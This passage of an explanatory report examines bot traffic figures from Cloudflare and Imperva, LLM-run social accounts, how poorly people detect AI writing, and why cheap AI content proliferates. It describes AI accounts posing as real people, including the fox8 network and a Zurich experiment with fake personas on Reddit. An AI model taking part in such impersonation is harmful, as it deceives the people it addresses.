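The HTML figure is closer to what most people mean by a visit, since it doesn't depend on how many pictures a page contains. But it is a poor guide to the internet as a whole, because much online activity happens in apps and videos that involve few web pages.

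A personal blog post, flyingpenguin's *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump*, accuses Prince of passing off the HTML figure as one for the whole internet while his own dashboard showed that about two-thirds of all traffic was human. The post's numbers are right, but "lying" is harsh, given that Cloudflare labelled the chart and let anyone switch it to all traffic.

A better objection is that bots had probably been ahead before. Prince dated the crossover to May 2026, and much of the press treated it as the first in the internet's history. But Cloudflare's own *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review* (Belson, 2025) shows that people made only about 43 per cent of HTML requests at the start of 2025. In the first days of June 2025, non-AI bots were 25 percentage points ahead of people, so people can't have made more than 37.5 per cent of requests. By 2 December, the human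 share had risen to 47 per cent.

The 42.6 per cent that alarmed people in June 2026 was therefore almost the same as the share 17 months earlier. The comparison may be inexact, because Cloudflare may have sorted requests differently for the review and the live chart. Prince said the date of the crossover was unclear because the data was "a bit messy", according to Tom's Hardware's *Bots have now passed human traffic online*.

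### Why Imperva's total is higher than Cloudflare's

Imperva presents its figure as a share of all web traffic, but it counts only traffic to the websites and applications it defends. TechnologyChecker argues that bots concentrate there because attackers target login pages, checkouts and APIs, which programs use to exchange data directly. Companies with a serious bot problem are also more likely to pay for protection.

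Cloudflare's customers are more varied. It manages traffic for more than a fifth of the web, according to *Bots now outnumber human traffic on the web* (Brady, 2026), and many small sites use it simply to load faster. Its network is still not a random sample, but Fastly, which also delivers web content for its customers, got a similar result. Fastly put bots at 29 per cent of traffic in the third quarter of 2025, according to Newswav's *Bots account for 29% of web traffic in Q3 2025, report says*. Cloudflare's figure for all requests in that quarter was 30 per cent.

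| Source | Whose data | What it covers | Period | Bot share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperva | Imperva | Traffic to protected sites and applications | 2025 | 53% |
| Belson | Cloudflare | Requests for HTML | 2 December 2025 | 53% |
| Rijo | Cloudflare | Requests for HTML | June 2026 | 57% |
| TechnologyChecker | Cloudflare | All requests | July to September 2026 | 35% |
| Newswav | Fastly | Traffic on Fastly's network | July to September 2025 | 29% |

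The companies agree more closely that bots' share of traffic is growing. HUMAN Security, which protects about 1,200 customers from fraud and bots, found that automated traffic grew by more than 23 per cent in 2025 while human traffic grew by about 3 per cent, according to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026). If bots had started with 30 per cent of traffic, those rates would have raised their share to 34 per cent in a year, which is close to the rise in Cloudflare's data. Bots are gaining share because their traffic is growing faster than human traffic, not because people are leaving the web.

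### How the companies recognise a bot

Servers cannot directly detect who is at the other end of a connection, so both companies infer it. Cloudflare gives each request a score from 1 to 99, which its *Glossary* defines as an indication of how likely the request is to have come from a bot. Low scores mean a bot is likely. In the public figures, a request with a score of 1 to 29 counts as a bot and one with 30 or more counts as human, according to Cloudflare's *Bot classes*.

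How a visitor identifies itself to a website is weak evidence of whether it is a bot. In June 2026, Chrome was the reported browser for 79 per cent of bot traffic on Cloudflare's network and 68 per cent of human traffic.

Bot counts can be wrong in both directions, because a bot that imitates a person well enough counts as human and a person with an unusual browser may count as a bot. The totals also shift when a company changes its classification rules. On 24 September 2026 the bot share in Cloudflare's data jumped by about two points, a rise that normally takes several months. The share rose on the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore. TechnologyChecker thinks Cloudflare probably started classifying more requests as automated, since bots in unrelated countries are unlikely to have changed their behaviour overnight.

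Imperva and Cloudflare both sell protection against bots, and alarming figures help them sell it. Cloudflare has a further interest because it is building a system that would let websites charge AI companies for each page their crawlers take. Prince promoted that idea in the same interviews where he discussed the crossover. These interests help explain why the higher of Cloudflare's two totals became the famous one, but they don't make the counts false, and Cloudflare publishes the data that its critics use against it.

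### Most bots never meet a reader

Osmonbekov (2026) connected these traffic figures to the theory in a Fortune article titled *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, though the browser-tab title says "partly right". But most of these bots don't create the fake people or content that the theory's believers complain about.

Cloudflare keeps a list of verified bots, whose operators identify themselves. In 2025, search engine crawlers made 40 per cent of the requests from these bots and AI crawlers 20 per cent, while tools that help companies rank higher in search results made over 13 per cent. Google's main crawler alone made more than a quarter of all verified bot requests. The list also includes a Google program that fetches the images in emails, so some of this bot traffic comes from people reading their email.

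AI-related bots have become more common since then. By June 2026 they accounted for about 34 per cent of bot traffic in TechnologyChecker's analysis, ahead of ordinary search crawlers at 27 per cent. Most of the AI bots collect text to train models. Rijo reports that training crawlers made 50.6 per cent of all traffic, but that must be their share of AI crawling, which TechnologyChecker put at 52 per cent in the same month. If Rijo's figure were correct, nearly nine in ten bot requests would come from companies training AI models.

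Unverified bots are often hostile. Imperva attributed 53 per cent of traffic to bots, and "bad bots" made up 40 percentage points of that share, according to Thales (2026). Typical attacks include trying stolen passwords on a login page until one works, copying a competitor's prices and buying up limited stock. Financial companies suffered 46 per cent of account takeover incidents. These attacks do real harm, but they don't show their victims bots posing as people.

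AI appears to account for little of this activity. Thales reports that the number of AI-driven requests Imperva blocks rose from 2 million to 25 million a day in 2025. Imperva blocked 17.2 trillion bot requests that year, or about 47 billion a day. If the two figures count the same kind of request, AI-driven bots made only about one in 1,900 of the blocked requests, even at 25 million a day.

Many bots don't get the page they request. In the third quarter of 2026, 47 per cent of crawler requests on Cloudflare's network succeeded, while 37 per cent ended in the kind of error servers return when they refuse a visitor or can't find a page, up from 14 per cent a year earlier. Requests that a website refuses still count as traffic, so sites can block more bots without lowering the bot share.

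The location of bots also shows that they have little to do with conversation. In June 2026 bots made 77 per cent of requests from Singapore and 12 per cent of those from Mexico. Singapore's share is higher because it has many data centres, which is where bots run.

### AI agents that browse for a person

Visits by an AI agent that looks something up for a person are hard to classify as human or bot activity. Suppose a man who used to open ten web pages to find a cheap flight now asks an agent, which opens 50. Human visits fall by ten and bot visits rise by 50, although he is still looking for the same thing. Sandi Besen, an engineer at IBM, made this point about Prince's figures in IBM's *The web's top user?* (2026). She said a single request to a research agent can set off about 20 searches.

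People prompt some of the traffic that counts as bot activity. OpenAI's ChatGPT-User bot, for example, visits web pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question. According to Cloudflare's data, the bot's traffic in 2025 rose and fell with the working week and dropped between June and August, when many students were on holiday.

An agent that works in its owner's ordinary browser, with the owner's log-in, may also be mistaken for a human. Imperva warns that agents now use the same interfaces and follow the same logic as customers, and Thales treats them as a third category beside good and bad bots.

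For now, AI agents produce too little traffic to change the totals much. Cloudflare's category for AI bots that act on a user's request grew more than 21-fold between January and early December 2025, but from a very low base. In the third quarter of 2026 it made up 3.7 per cent of AI crawling, which is only part of bot traffic. HUMAN Security also found that agents' traffic grew rapidly in 2025 but remained a tiny share of the total.

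Prince told The Verge's Decoder podcast in September 2026 that there could be a thousand times as much automated traffic as human traffic in about five years. For that to happen, the number of bot requests per human request would have to nearly quadruple every year from June's figures. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, that ratio rose by 28 per cent across all requests. At that rate, bots would make just under two requests for every human request after five more years.

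Prince added, "I've gone wrong so far in every prediction that I've made on this". His predictions have been too cautious; in November 2025, he expected the crossover in the second half of 2027. Agents could also spread much faster than crawlers did. But a thousandfold majority would require a sharp break from the current trend.

### Accounts are much harder to count

Outside researchers, who lack the platforms' records, usually train software on accounts that people have labelled as human or automated. The software checks for signals such as constant posting through the night, a recent creation date, odd patterns of followers, or the same text on many accounts.

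Onur Varol and colleagues estimated in 2017 that between 9 and 15 per cent of active Twitter accounts were bots. Twitter used to tell investors that false or spam accounts made up fewer than 5 per cent of its daily users. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because an account that automatically posts earthquake alerts is a bot but not spam, and a person can run a fake account by hand.

Language models make bots harder to detect from their text. Someone running a hundred older bots had to write a hundred messages or let the bots repeat one another. A model can write a different message for each account, keep up a consistent personality and answer whatever someone has just said. Timing, shared links and networks of followers can still reveal the bots, but a careful operator can vary those as well.

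In 2023, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer of Indiana University described fox8, a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT. Many of the accounts' posts promoted suspicious websites about cryptocurrency. The researchers found the network by searching for phrases such as "as an AI language model", which ChatGPT tended to use when it refused a request. The accounts had posted these refusals with their other content, and the search would probably have missed them if their operator had deleted the refusals. The researchers also tested existing detection software on the network, and it couldn't reliably tell the accounts from human ones.

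Altman was right that there were LLM-run accounts on X, and they had been there for at least two years. It is unclear whether there were "a lot" of them. The estimate by Varol and colleagues predates ChatGPT, Twitter's 5 per cent covered false and spam accounts of every kind, and fox8 is a single, carelessly run network. None of these measures the share of X accounts run by language models.

Outside researchers have also lost access to much of the data they would need. X ended free access to its data in 2023, and access on the scale that earlier bot studies used became too expensive for most universities. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

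Platforms report how many accounts they remove, but those numbers are easy to misread. Meta removed about a billion fake accounts from Facebook in the first quarter of 2025, yet it estimated that only about 3 per cent of Facebook's monthly users were fake. Both can be true because Meta catches most fake accounts shortly after someone creates them, and a spammer whose account is removed can create another. A rise in removals may mean more fake accounts, better detection or more persistent spammers. In these reports, "fake" describes who is behind an account, not whether a model writes its posts.

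### An experiment on Reddit, and a site for agents

Researchers at the University of Zurich showed how well comments written by AI can blend in. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with nearly four million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts posed as people such as a rape survivor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, a model first guessed the other person's age, sex and politics from their earlier posts.

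The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. Members of the forum award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind, and the AI comments earned over a hundred. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the comments were three to six times as persuasive as the human baseline. The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them. The moderators complained to the university, and the researchers decided not to publish.

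The experiment is good evidence that AI accounts can take part in long arguments without members exposing them, although Reddit said its own systems had caught many of the accounts. It was not a fair test of fully automatic accounts, because the researchers reviewed the comments before posting them. It also can't be used to estimate how common such accounts are, because the researchers didn't know how many other people were running them on the forum.

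Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026, was meant for AI agents to post on while people watched. It soon claimed to have about 1.5 million agents. The security company Wiz then found an exposed database showing that about 17,000 people owned them, or roughly one person for every 88 agents. Wiz also found that the site had no way to check whether a poster was an AI, so people could pose as agents.

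## Why do posts by real people now seem fake?

Posts by real people can seem fake because many readers watch for AI writing but are bad at recognising it. People have also picked up some of the words that chatbots favour, although the measured change in how they talk is small.

### The thread that Altman took for bots

On 8 September 2025, five days after his post about LLM-run accounts, Altman described on X a strange experience reading r/ClaudeCode, a Reddit forum about Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. Many people there were praising Codex, OpenAI's competing tool. "I assume it's all fake/bots", he wrote, according to Fortune, even though he knew that Codex was growing strongly and that the trend was real.

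He suggested several causes:

- Real people "have picked up quirks of LLM-speak".
- People who spend a lot of time online drift together in what they think and say.
- Hype swings between extremes, from "it's so over" to "we're so back".
- Platforms push for engagement, and creators' pay depends on it.
- Other companies had astroturfed OpenAI, which made him "extra sensitive". (Astroturfing is paid or organised posting that looks like spontaneous opinion.)
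- There were "probably some bots".

Altman wrote that, as a result, the parts of Twitter and Reddit that discuss AI felt "very fake" in a way they hadn't a year or two before.

Most of Altman's explanations for why posts seem fake were about people, and he listed bots last, in brackets. But TechCrunch, in a story quoted by Slashdot's *Sam Altman Says Bots Are Making Social Media Feel 'Fake'*, reported that he had realised bots made it impossible to know whether people wrote social media posts.

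A user who identified as the forum's founding moderator replied to Altman, according to Cryptorank's *Sam Altman admits the internet already feels run by AI*. The user agreed that the comments might look bot-like, but said that none of the accounts triggered spam filters and that most were at least five years old and active across hundreds of forums. The tone had changed since OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, because many newcomers preferred Codex and a vocal group pushed back.

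The age of the accounts is good evidence that they weren't a batch of newly created bots. It isn't conclusive, since spammers can buy or steal old accounts, and the University of Zurich's AI accounts argued on Reddit for months without members exposing them. The moderator also admitted having no reliable way to check whether anyone had paid the posters.

Astroturfing by competitors is an odd explanation for this thread, because a company that wanted to hurt OpenAI would have little reason to pay for praise of Codex. Past astroturfing may explain why Altman was suspicious, but he named no companies and gave no evidence.

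Ordinary crowd behaviour could explain much of why real people's posts seem fake. So many people were announcing their move to Codex that one user asked, "Is it possible to switch to codex without posting a topic on Reddit?" Users who leave Claude Code have news to post, unlike those who stay, so a forum about it can fill up with near-identical messages from people who have never been in contact. This fits what Altman wrote about online crowds and hype, but neither he nor the moderator had measured the effect.

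### Do people now talk like chatbots?

Researchers have tested Altman's point about LLM-speak mostly by studying speech, because a writer who uses "delve" in a post may have pasted it from a chatbot. In an unscripted conversation, people have to come up with the word themselves.

The largest study is *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* by Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), who have since extended it with data up to April 2026. They had OpenAI's models edit human-written texts and scored each word by how much more common it became. "Delve" scored at or near the top. They then transcribed podcasts and kept 824,634 episodes of unscripted conversation.

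Researchers estimated how often podcasters would have said "delve" without ChatGPT by combining the frequencies of other words that the models neither overused nor underused. They chose a mix whose use had matched that of "delve" before ChatGPT's release. The gap between this estimate and how often podcasters actually said "delve" is the apparent effect of ChatGPT.

In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing "delve" was about 44 per cent higher than expected 13 to 18 months after the release (95 per cent interval 22 to 63). It was about 30 per cent higher in education and business podcasts, 9 per cent higher in a general sample, and slightly lower than expected in sports. The rise extended beyond "delve". Of the 36 words most typical of the models' writing, 28 became more common, although only 13 of those increases were statistically clear.

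Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024. In the last six months of data, it was 15 per cent below the expected level in science and technology podcasts and 35 per cent below in the general sample. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people began avoiding the word once it was known as a sign of AI. OpenAI's newer models also use it much less, so it is now an outdated clue. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed more common than expected.

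Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup", chosen at random for each player. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the players described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent of the time. Only 15 players had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. People copy one another's words to a similar extent, and three minutes is a short delay for testing whether a habit lasts, but the experiment shows that a chatbot can change someone's choice of words without their noticing.

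In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) compared 22.1 million words of conversation from 17 podcasts, mostly about science and technology, before and after 2022. The change they found was small. Of 20 words associated with AI, 14 became more common and six less common. Their use rose by about 23 per cent in an average that limits the influence of the most common words, while the use of synonyms such as "explore" and "investigate" barely changed.

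But combined use of the 20 words rose only 4 per cent, from 214 to 223 per million words, because some of the more common ones, such as "realm" and "crucial", declined. "Delve" rose from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words. At 150 words a minute, a listener would hear it about once every 26 hours of conversation instead of once every 38.

Few listeners would notice the shift in podcasters' speech. People on AI forums may have changed more, since many of them use chatbots all day, but Anderson and colleagues deliberately chose podcasters who were also likely to have encountered a lot of AI text. They leave open whether AI caused the shift.

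The evidence on writing is weaker. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students with access to AI submitted essays containing detectable AI text, but the traces were gone when they wrote without AI a week later. A detector could miss a few borrowed words, but the result is evidence against the idea that a session with a chatbot soon makes people write like one. *Writing in Symbiosis* (2025) reports that online discussion moved towards the style of language models in early 2023 and partly back again from late 2023. That resembles the rise and fall of "delve", but some of those writers may have pasted AI text at first and later stopped.

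### What the rise in em dashes shows

Altman may have seen more LLM-speak because there is more AI text online, even if people write as they always did. Pew Research Center counted some typical features of AI writing on English-language pages published since ChatGPT's release. Compared with 2023, em dashes were about twice as frequent in 2026, and sentences like "it's not just X, it's Y" were nearly three times as frequent. Commas before the "and" in a list were up by 63 per cent. The frequency of a set of words including "delve", "tapestry" and "testament" had more than doubled, mostly during 2023.

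These counts mix human and AI text, so AI text alone could account for the increases, even if people haven't changed how they write. Em dashes rose from 5.8 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 11.2 in 2026. If people still used them at the old rate and AI wrote 35 per cent of the text, which is roughly the share of these pages that the detector flagged, the AI text would need about 21 em dashes per 10,000 words, less than four times the old rate. On the same assumptions, AI text would need to use "it's not just X, it's Y" at about six times the old rate. Both rates seem plausible, since chatbots are notorious for these habits.

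The phrase "it's not just X, it's Y" has nearly tripled in frequency but still appears only about once in 4,200 words. Em dashes were common long before chatbots, so readers who have learned to distrust them will distrust many people who have always used them.

### How well people recognise AI writing

Most people do little better than chance at telling AI-altered posts from human ones. In an experiment from November 2026, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues showed 214 LinkedIn users one human post each and three that an AI model had rewritten (*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, 2026). The originals were all from before 2020. Readers correctly identified 43 per cent of the rewritten posts as AI-altered, and wrongly said the same of 22 per cent of the human posts. Overall, they were right 49 per cent of the time, wrong 38 per cent and undecided for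 the rest.

The rewritten posts began as human drafts, which probably makes them harder to recognise than posts a bot writes from scratch. But Joos and colleagues told readers to think about who wrote each post, which people scrolling through a feed may not do. Readers caught slightly more of the posts when the model's instructions included "make it not sound like AI" than when it was only asked to refine them.

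Results for tweets are similar. *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) found that people could tell AI tweets from human ones about 61 per cent of the time when an ordinary model wrote the AI tweets, and 54 per cent when the model had been trained to imitate real tweets.

Professional knowledge of a subject doesn't seem to help people spot AI text much. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such experiments, describes one in which 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57 per cent of AI texts and 64 per cent of human ones. In another, 45 psychologists and psychotherapists couldn't tell AI advice from an expert's.

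Practice with chatbots helps people recognise AI writing, at least in longer texts. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid nine people to judge whether articles of up to 1,000 words were written by AI. The five who often used language models for writing caught 93 per cent of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 4 per cent of the human ones. The other four were close to guessing, catching 57 per cent and wrongly flagging 52 per cent. Yet they rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5, not far below the practised readers' 4.4.

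The less experienced readers tended to suspect any fancy word or neutral tone, while the practised readers knew which words and sentence patterns the models overused. Those clues can go out of date. When Russell and colleagues switched to a newer OpenAI model, one of the five practised readers went from catching nearly all the AI articles to 17 per cent of them, although the other four still did well.

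Altman may well be a practised reader, but a Reddit comment contains far fewer clues than an article. Praise may be especially hard to tell apart from AI text. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises research showing that AI text tends to be more positive than human text and to use fewer words that express uncertainty, such as "might". A delighted customer who has just switched to Codex is likely to write similarly.

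### Why short posts are hard for detectors too

Detectors such as Binoculars do worse on short posts because they average a score over all the words, and an average over a few words varies a lot by chance. Similarly, seven heads in ten coin tosses is unremarkable, but 140 heads in 200 would be strong evidence of a biased coin.

Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, worked out what this does to false positives. Suppose a cutoff gives a certain false positive rate for texts of n₀ tokens, and the average score of human text doesn't depend on length. For texts of n tokens, the rate becomes

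false positive rate = 1 − Φ(z × √(n / n₀)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the value that gives the original rate when n = n₀. A cutoff that wrongly flags 1 per cent of human texts at 200 tokens would wrongly flag 5 per cent at 100 tokens and 12 per cent at 50.

In Janga and Zhan's tests, the AI-text detector Binoculars flagged 29 per cent of human texts that were only ten tokens long, using a cutoff meant to flag 5 per cent at 200 tokens. A stricter cutoff for short texts brought false positives back to about 5 per cent, but Binoculars then caught only 11 per cent of AI texts at ten tokens, compared with 59 per cent at 200. Two other detectors flagged hardly any short texts, whether human or AI. Janga and Zhan advise against basing any decision about an individual on a short-text detector alone.

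Commercial detectors do better. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three of them on restaurant reviews and on Amazon reviews averaging about 80 words. Pangram wrongly flagged no more than 1 per cent of the human reviews and missed no more than 2 per cent of the AI ones. It also remained fairly accurate on texts under 50 words, for which Jabarian and Imas judged GPTZero and OriginalityAI unsuitable.

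Pangram is more cautious about its own detector, which requires at least 50 words because a single clue proves little (Pangram, 2025). In its data, "delve" was nearly 15 times as common in AI writing as in human writing, but anyone can write it. A good detector could therefore help with the longer posts on r/ClaudeCode, but not with the one-line replies typical of X. Altman did not mention checking posts with a detector.

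### Most suspected posts may be human

A reader who usually spots bots can still be wrong about most of the posts they suspect. Suppose, for illustration, that bots write 5 per cent of the posts in a feed, and that a reader suspects 70 per cent of the bots' posts and 20 per cent of the human ones. Out of 1,000 posts, the reader suspects 35 of the 50 by bots and 190 of the 950 by people. Only 35 of those 225 posts, or about 16 per cent, are by bots. Most of the suspected posts are by people because human posts are so much more common, even though the reader suspects a much smaller share of them.

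The same calculation with the rates from the experiments gives the results below. It assumes that AI writes 5 per cent of posts and that readers would do as well on a feed as they did in the experiments.

| Readers | AI texts they suspected | Human texts they suspected | Suspicions that would be right if AI wrote 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative reader | 70% | 20% | 16% |
| LinkedIn users (Joos and colleagues) | 43% | 22% | 9% |
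| Inexperienced readers (Russell and colleagues) | 57% | 52% | 5% |
| Practised readers (Russell and colleagues) | 93% | 4% | 55% |

Even the practised readers would be wrong nearly half the time. In the LinkedIn experiment, 85 per cent of the suspicions were right, but only because AI had rewritten three-quarters of the posts. Readers' accuracy depends heavily on how much of the text is AI-written, and someone scrolling through a feed doesn't know that.

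The overall feeling of fakeness is also a poor guide to changes in the number of bots. The illustrative reader suspects 22.5 per cent of the feed. If the bots' share of posts doubled from 5 to 10 per cent, the reader would suspect 25 per cent, a barely noticeable change. But if the bots' share stayed at 5 per cent and the reader became warier, suspecting 40 per cent of human posts instead of 20, the reader would suspect 41.5 per cent of the feed. Altman felt that things had changed in a year or two. Bots may have become more common in that time, but people also talked much more about bots and how to recognise AI writing.

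Altman was judging a whole thread, and many suspicious posts can be better evidence than one only if the reader's mistakes are largely independent. If real users share the same opinions, jokes and phrases, whatever makes one post seem fake will make the others seem fake too, so reading 50 of them adds little. Accounts that all appeared in the same week would be better evidence, but the moderator reported the opposite.

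A feeling that everything is fake is therefore weak evidence of how many bots there are, and so is Altman's post of 3 September.

### What suspicion costs real people

False suspicion does harm even where there are no bots. Joos and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment with Airbnb profiles, all written by people. Readers who believed the set mixed human and AI writing placed less trust in the profiles they suspected were AI-written, but this didn't happen when readers believed AI had written them all. Social media feeds also mix human and AI writing. However, a later experiment that labelled both human and AI texts as AI-generated found no significant loss of credibility.

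In *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026), a study of question-and-answer sites, most survey respondents were confident they could tell AI content from human writing, but interviewees often struggled to do so. These sites depend on readers believing that an answer comes from someone's real experience. A person who writes a careful answer and is accused of using AI has less reason to write another.

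Authors face the same problem. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) examined 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers and found that the reviewer suspected AI authorship in 4.4 per cent of them. Some of the suspicions seem well founded, because several reviewers of the same book independently pointed to evidence such as pasted ChatGPT answers or an author who didn't seem to exist. Other reviewers used "AI-generated" as a general insult for shallow or formulaic writing. People produced a lot of such writing before 2022, and an author accused of using AI can hardly disprove it.

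A book's subject also seemed to affect whether reviewers suspected AI. They suspected it in 13 of 37 critical reviews (35 per cent) of books about generative AI, but in less than 6 per cent of those in any other category. Some of the generative AI books probably do contain more AI text, since many are self-published. But Dibia also suggests that reading about AI makes people think of the accusation. That could apply to Altman, who said the parts of Twitter and Reddit about AI felt fake.

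Some people may face more suspicion because of how they write. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that a detector flagged Reddit posts from autism forums more often than posts from other forums. The detector was an old one that OpenAI built to recognise text from GPT-2, and Jabarian and Imas found that a similar tool wrongly flagged between 31 and 78 per cent of human texts, depending on the type of text, so the result may not hold for current detectors. Still, human readers could make the same mistake if they treat an unusual style as proof that a machine wrote a post.

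People who expect suspicion may start to write defensively. For *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), researchers warned some writers about AI detection, then asked judges to compare their texts with texts by writers they had not warned. The judges picked the warned writer's text as the human one in 54 per cent of 1,999 comparisons, about four points above chance. The researchers had expected warned writers to edit more carefully to sound human, which may explain the difference.

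## Why is so much AI content published?

People publish so much AI content because it costs almost nothing to make, so a few views or one new customer can pay for it. Chatbots and AI search summaries also use publishers' work to answer questions and send fewer readers to the publishers, which makes human writing harder to fund. Both trends increase the share of published content that is made by AI, without anyone having to plan it.

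### How few views a cheap article needs

For a page that earns money from advertising,

views needed to break even = 1,000 × cost of the article / advertising revenue per 1,000 views.

If a site earns $5 per 1,000 views, an article that costs $50 to produce needs 10,000 views to pay for itself, while one that costs five cents needs only 10.

Five cents per article may be too high. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement. Their lawyers calculated that generating a million 500-word news-style articles would cost about $6,800 at OpenAI's published prices, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. That is two-thirds of a cent per article, which the revenue from two views would cover. The estimate leaves out web hosting and the time spent setting up the system, but an operator can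 spread those costs over all the articles.

The Times spends close to $2 billion a year on about half a million works, or roughly $4,000 each. At $5 per 1,000 views, each work would need 800,000 views to break even, which helps explain why the Times relies on subscriptions.

Low costs also mean that a publisher no longer has to guess what readers want. With $500, a publisher could buy ten articles at $50 each or 10,000 at five cents each. If 99 per cent of the cheap articles get no views and the other 100 get 1,500 each, the site earns $750 and makes a profit of $250.

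Readers' time doesn't grow with the number of articles, so the average article gets fewer views as more publishers do this. A publisher paying $50 per article has to stop when the average falls below 10,000 views, but one paying five cents can continue until it falls below 10.

### How platforms reward volume

Publishing more pages can bring in more search traffic because every query is a separate chance to attract a visitor. A publisher can generate a page for each of thousands of rare questions, and none of the questions needs to be popular. Since March 2024, Google has banned "scaled content abuse", which means producing large numbers of unhelpful pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people or machines write them. Graphite found that AI articles also tend to rank below human ones, but they cost so little to produce that a low ranking can still be profitable.

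The publishers' lawyers gave the example of Prism News, which they described as 200 AI-generated publications that posed as local newsrooms and hobby sites and had four employees between them. Integral Ad Science, which checks where companies' adverts appear, warned in July 2025 of individual sites posting up to 1,200 articles a day. At the lawyers' price, that many articles would cost about $8, and about 1,600 views would cover it.

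In September 2025, newspapers told a court that ChatGPT and similar tools had caused a "proliferation" of "pink slime" sites, which are low-quality sites that imitate local news, according to Bloomberg Law's *Newspapers Demand OpenAI Disclose ChatGPT Use For ‘Pink Slime’* (2025). This was still an allegation, and the newspapers were asking for OpenAI's records to support it. By then, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had counted more than 1,200 AI-generated news sites with little human oversight.

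In September 2025, the start-up Inception Point AI told The Hollywood Reporter that it was making about 3,000 podcast episodes a week for $1 or less each. At that cost, an episode needed only about 20 listeners to make a profit, not counting the company's overheads.

Recommendation feeds make it easier for new accounts to find an audience, even without followers or people searching for their videos. The platform can show a video to a few people, and then to many more if they keep watching. Kapwing, which sells video-editing software, examined 15,000 of the most popular YouTube channels in late 2025 and found 278 that published only low-quality AI videos. Together, those channels had 63 billion views and earned an estimated $117 million a year, an average of about $420,000 each. Kapwing based its income estimate on public view counts, not YouTube's payment records.

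Those 278 channels were less than 2 per cent of the total. But when Kapwing opened a new YouTube account, 104 of the first 500 short videos it was shown, or 21 per cent, were AI-generated. Regular users may see far fewer, because a new account has no viewing history. YouTube shares advertising revenue with creators, and in July 2025 it clarified that mass-produced, repetitive videos don't qualify, though it still has to decide which videos fit that description.

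X's payments to users are the most relevant to Altman's remark about LLM-run accounts. X began sharing revenue with paying subscribers in 2023, and from late 2024 the amount depended on how much other subscribers engaged with their posts. To qualify in 2025, an account needed five million views in three months, or about 56,000 a day. A person with no following would struggle to reach that with a few posts, but a program that posts 500 replies a day under popular posts needs only about 110 views per reply. The payments give people a clear reason to run the kind of account Altman described, but nobody outside X knows how many do it for the money.

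### Fraud, spam and ordinary use

Some AI content isn't meant for an audience. In November 2025 the music streaming service Deezer reported receiving 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, 34 per cent of all new music delivered to it. These tracks made up only about 0.5 per cent of streams, and Deezer judged up to 70 per cent of those streams fraudulent. If that upper figure is right, real listening to AI tracks came to about 0.15 per cent of streams.

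Streaming fraud works because services pay according to how often a track is played, and a bot can play it. In September 2024, US prosecutors charged a musician, Michael Smith, with running such a scheme. He estimated that his 1,040 bot accounts could play about 661,000 songs a day, which would earn around $3,300 at half a cent each. That many plays of one unknown song would look suspicious, but spread over 100,000 AI-generated songs, they come to fewer than seven plays per song a day. Smith needed a huge catalogue to hide the bots. Prosecutors put his total royalties at more than $10 million.

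Spam differs from fraud because spammers want real people to read their pages, even if the pages are nearly worthless to those readers. Prism News, as the lawyers describe it, is also deceptive, because readers would think a local newsroom had reported the stories.

Much AI writing is published for ordinary reasons. A dog walker who needs a website might pay a copywriter $300 or get a chatbot to write the page in ten minutes. The page carries no advertising and is worthwhile if it brings in one new customer. The dog walker, the prices and the telephone number are all real. Someone writing in a second language may use a chatbot to correct a post they have thought about carefully. Studies that use detectors to estimate how many web pages are AI-written may count both texts.

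AI text is most common on obscure commercial sites, where both small businesses and spammers publish. Detectors estimate how a text was written, not why, so the studies can't show how much of it is spam. This evidence doesn't justify treating the whole 24 per cent as junk or assuming that most of it comes from small businesses.

### How AI answers reduce publishers' readership

For most of the web's history, publishers let search engines copy their pages because search engines sent them readers. Those readers saw advertisements or bought subscriptions, which paid for more articles. A chatbot or an AI search summary can use the same articles to answer a reader's question directly, so fewer people need to visit the site.

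Cloudflare's Matthew Prince has compared how many pages companies copy from websites with how many visitors they send back. In 2015 Google copied two pages for every visitor, according to figures the publishers cite in court. By June 2025 Google was copying 18 and OpenAI 1,500. OpenAI's ratio exaggerates how rarely people click on links in ChatGPT, because its crawlers also collect text to train models, which was always unlikely to send publishers any readers. But the ratio does show how little traffic publishers get in return for the pages OpenAI copies.

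### What the unsealed filing contains

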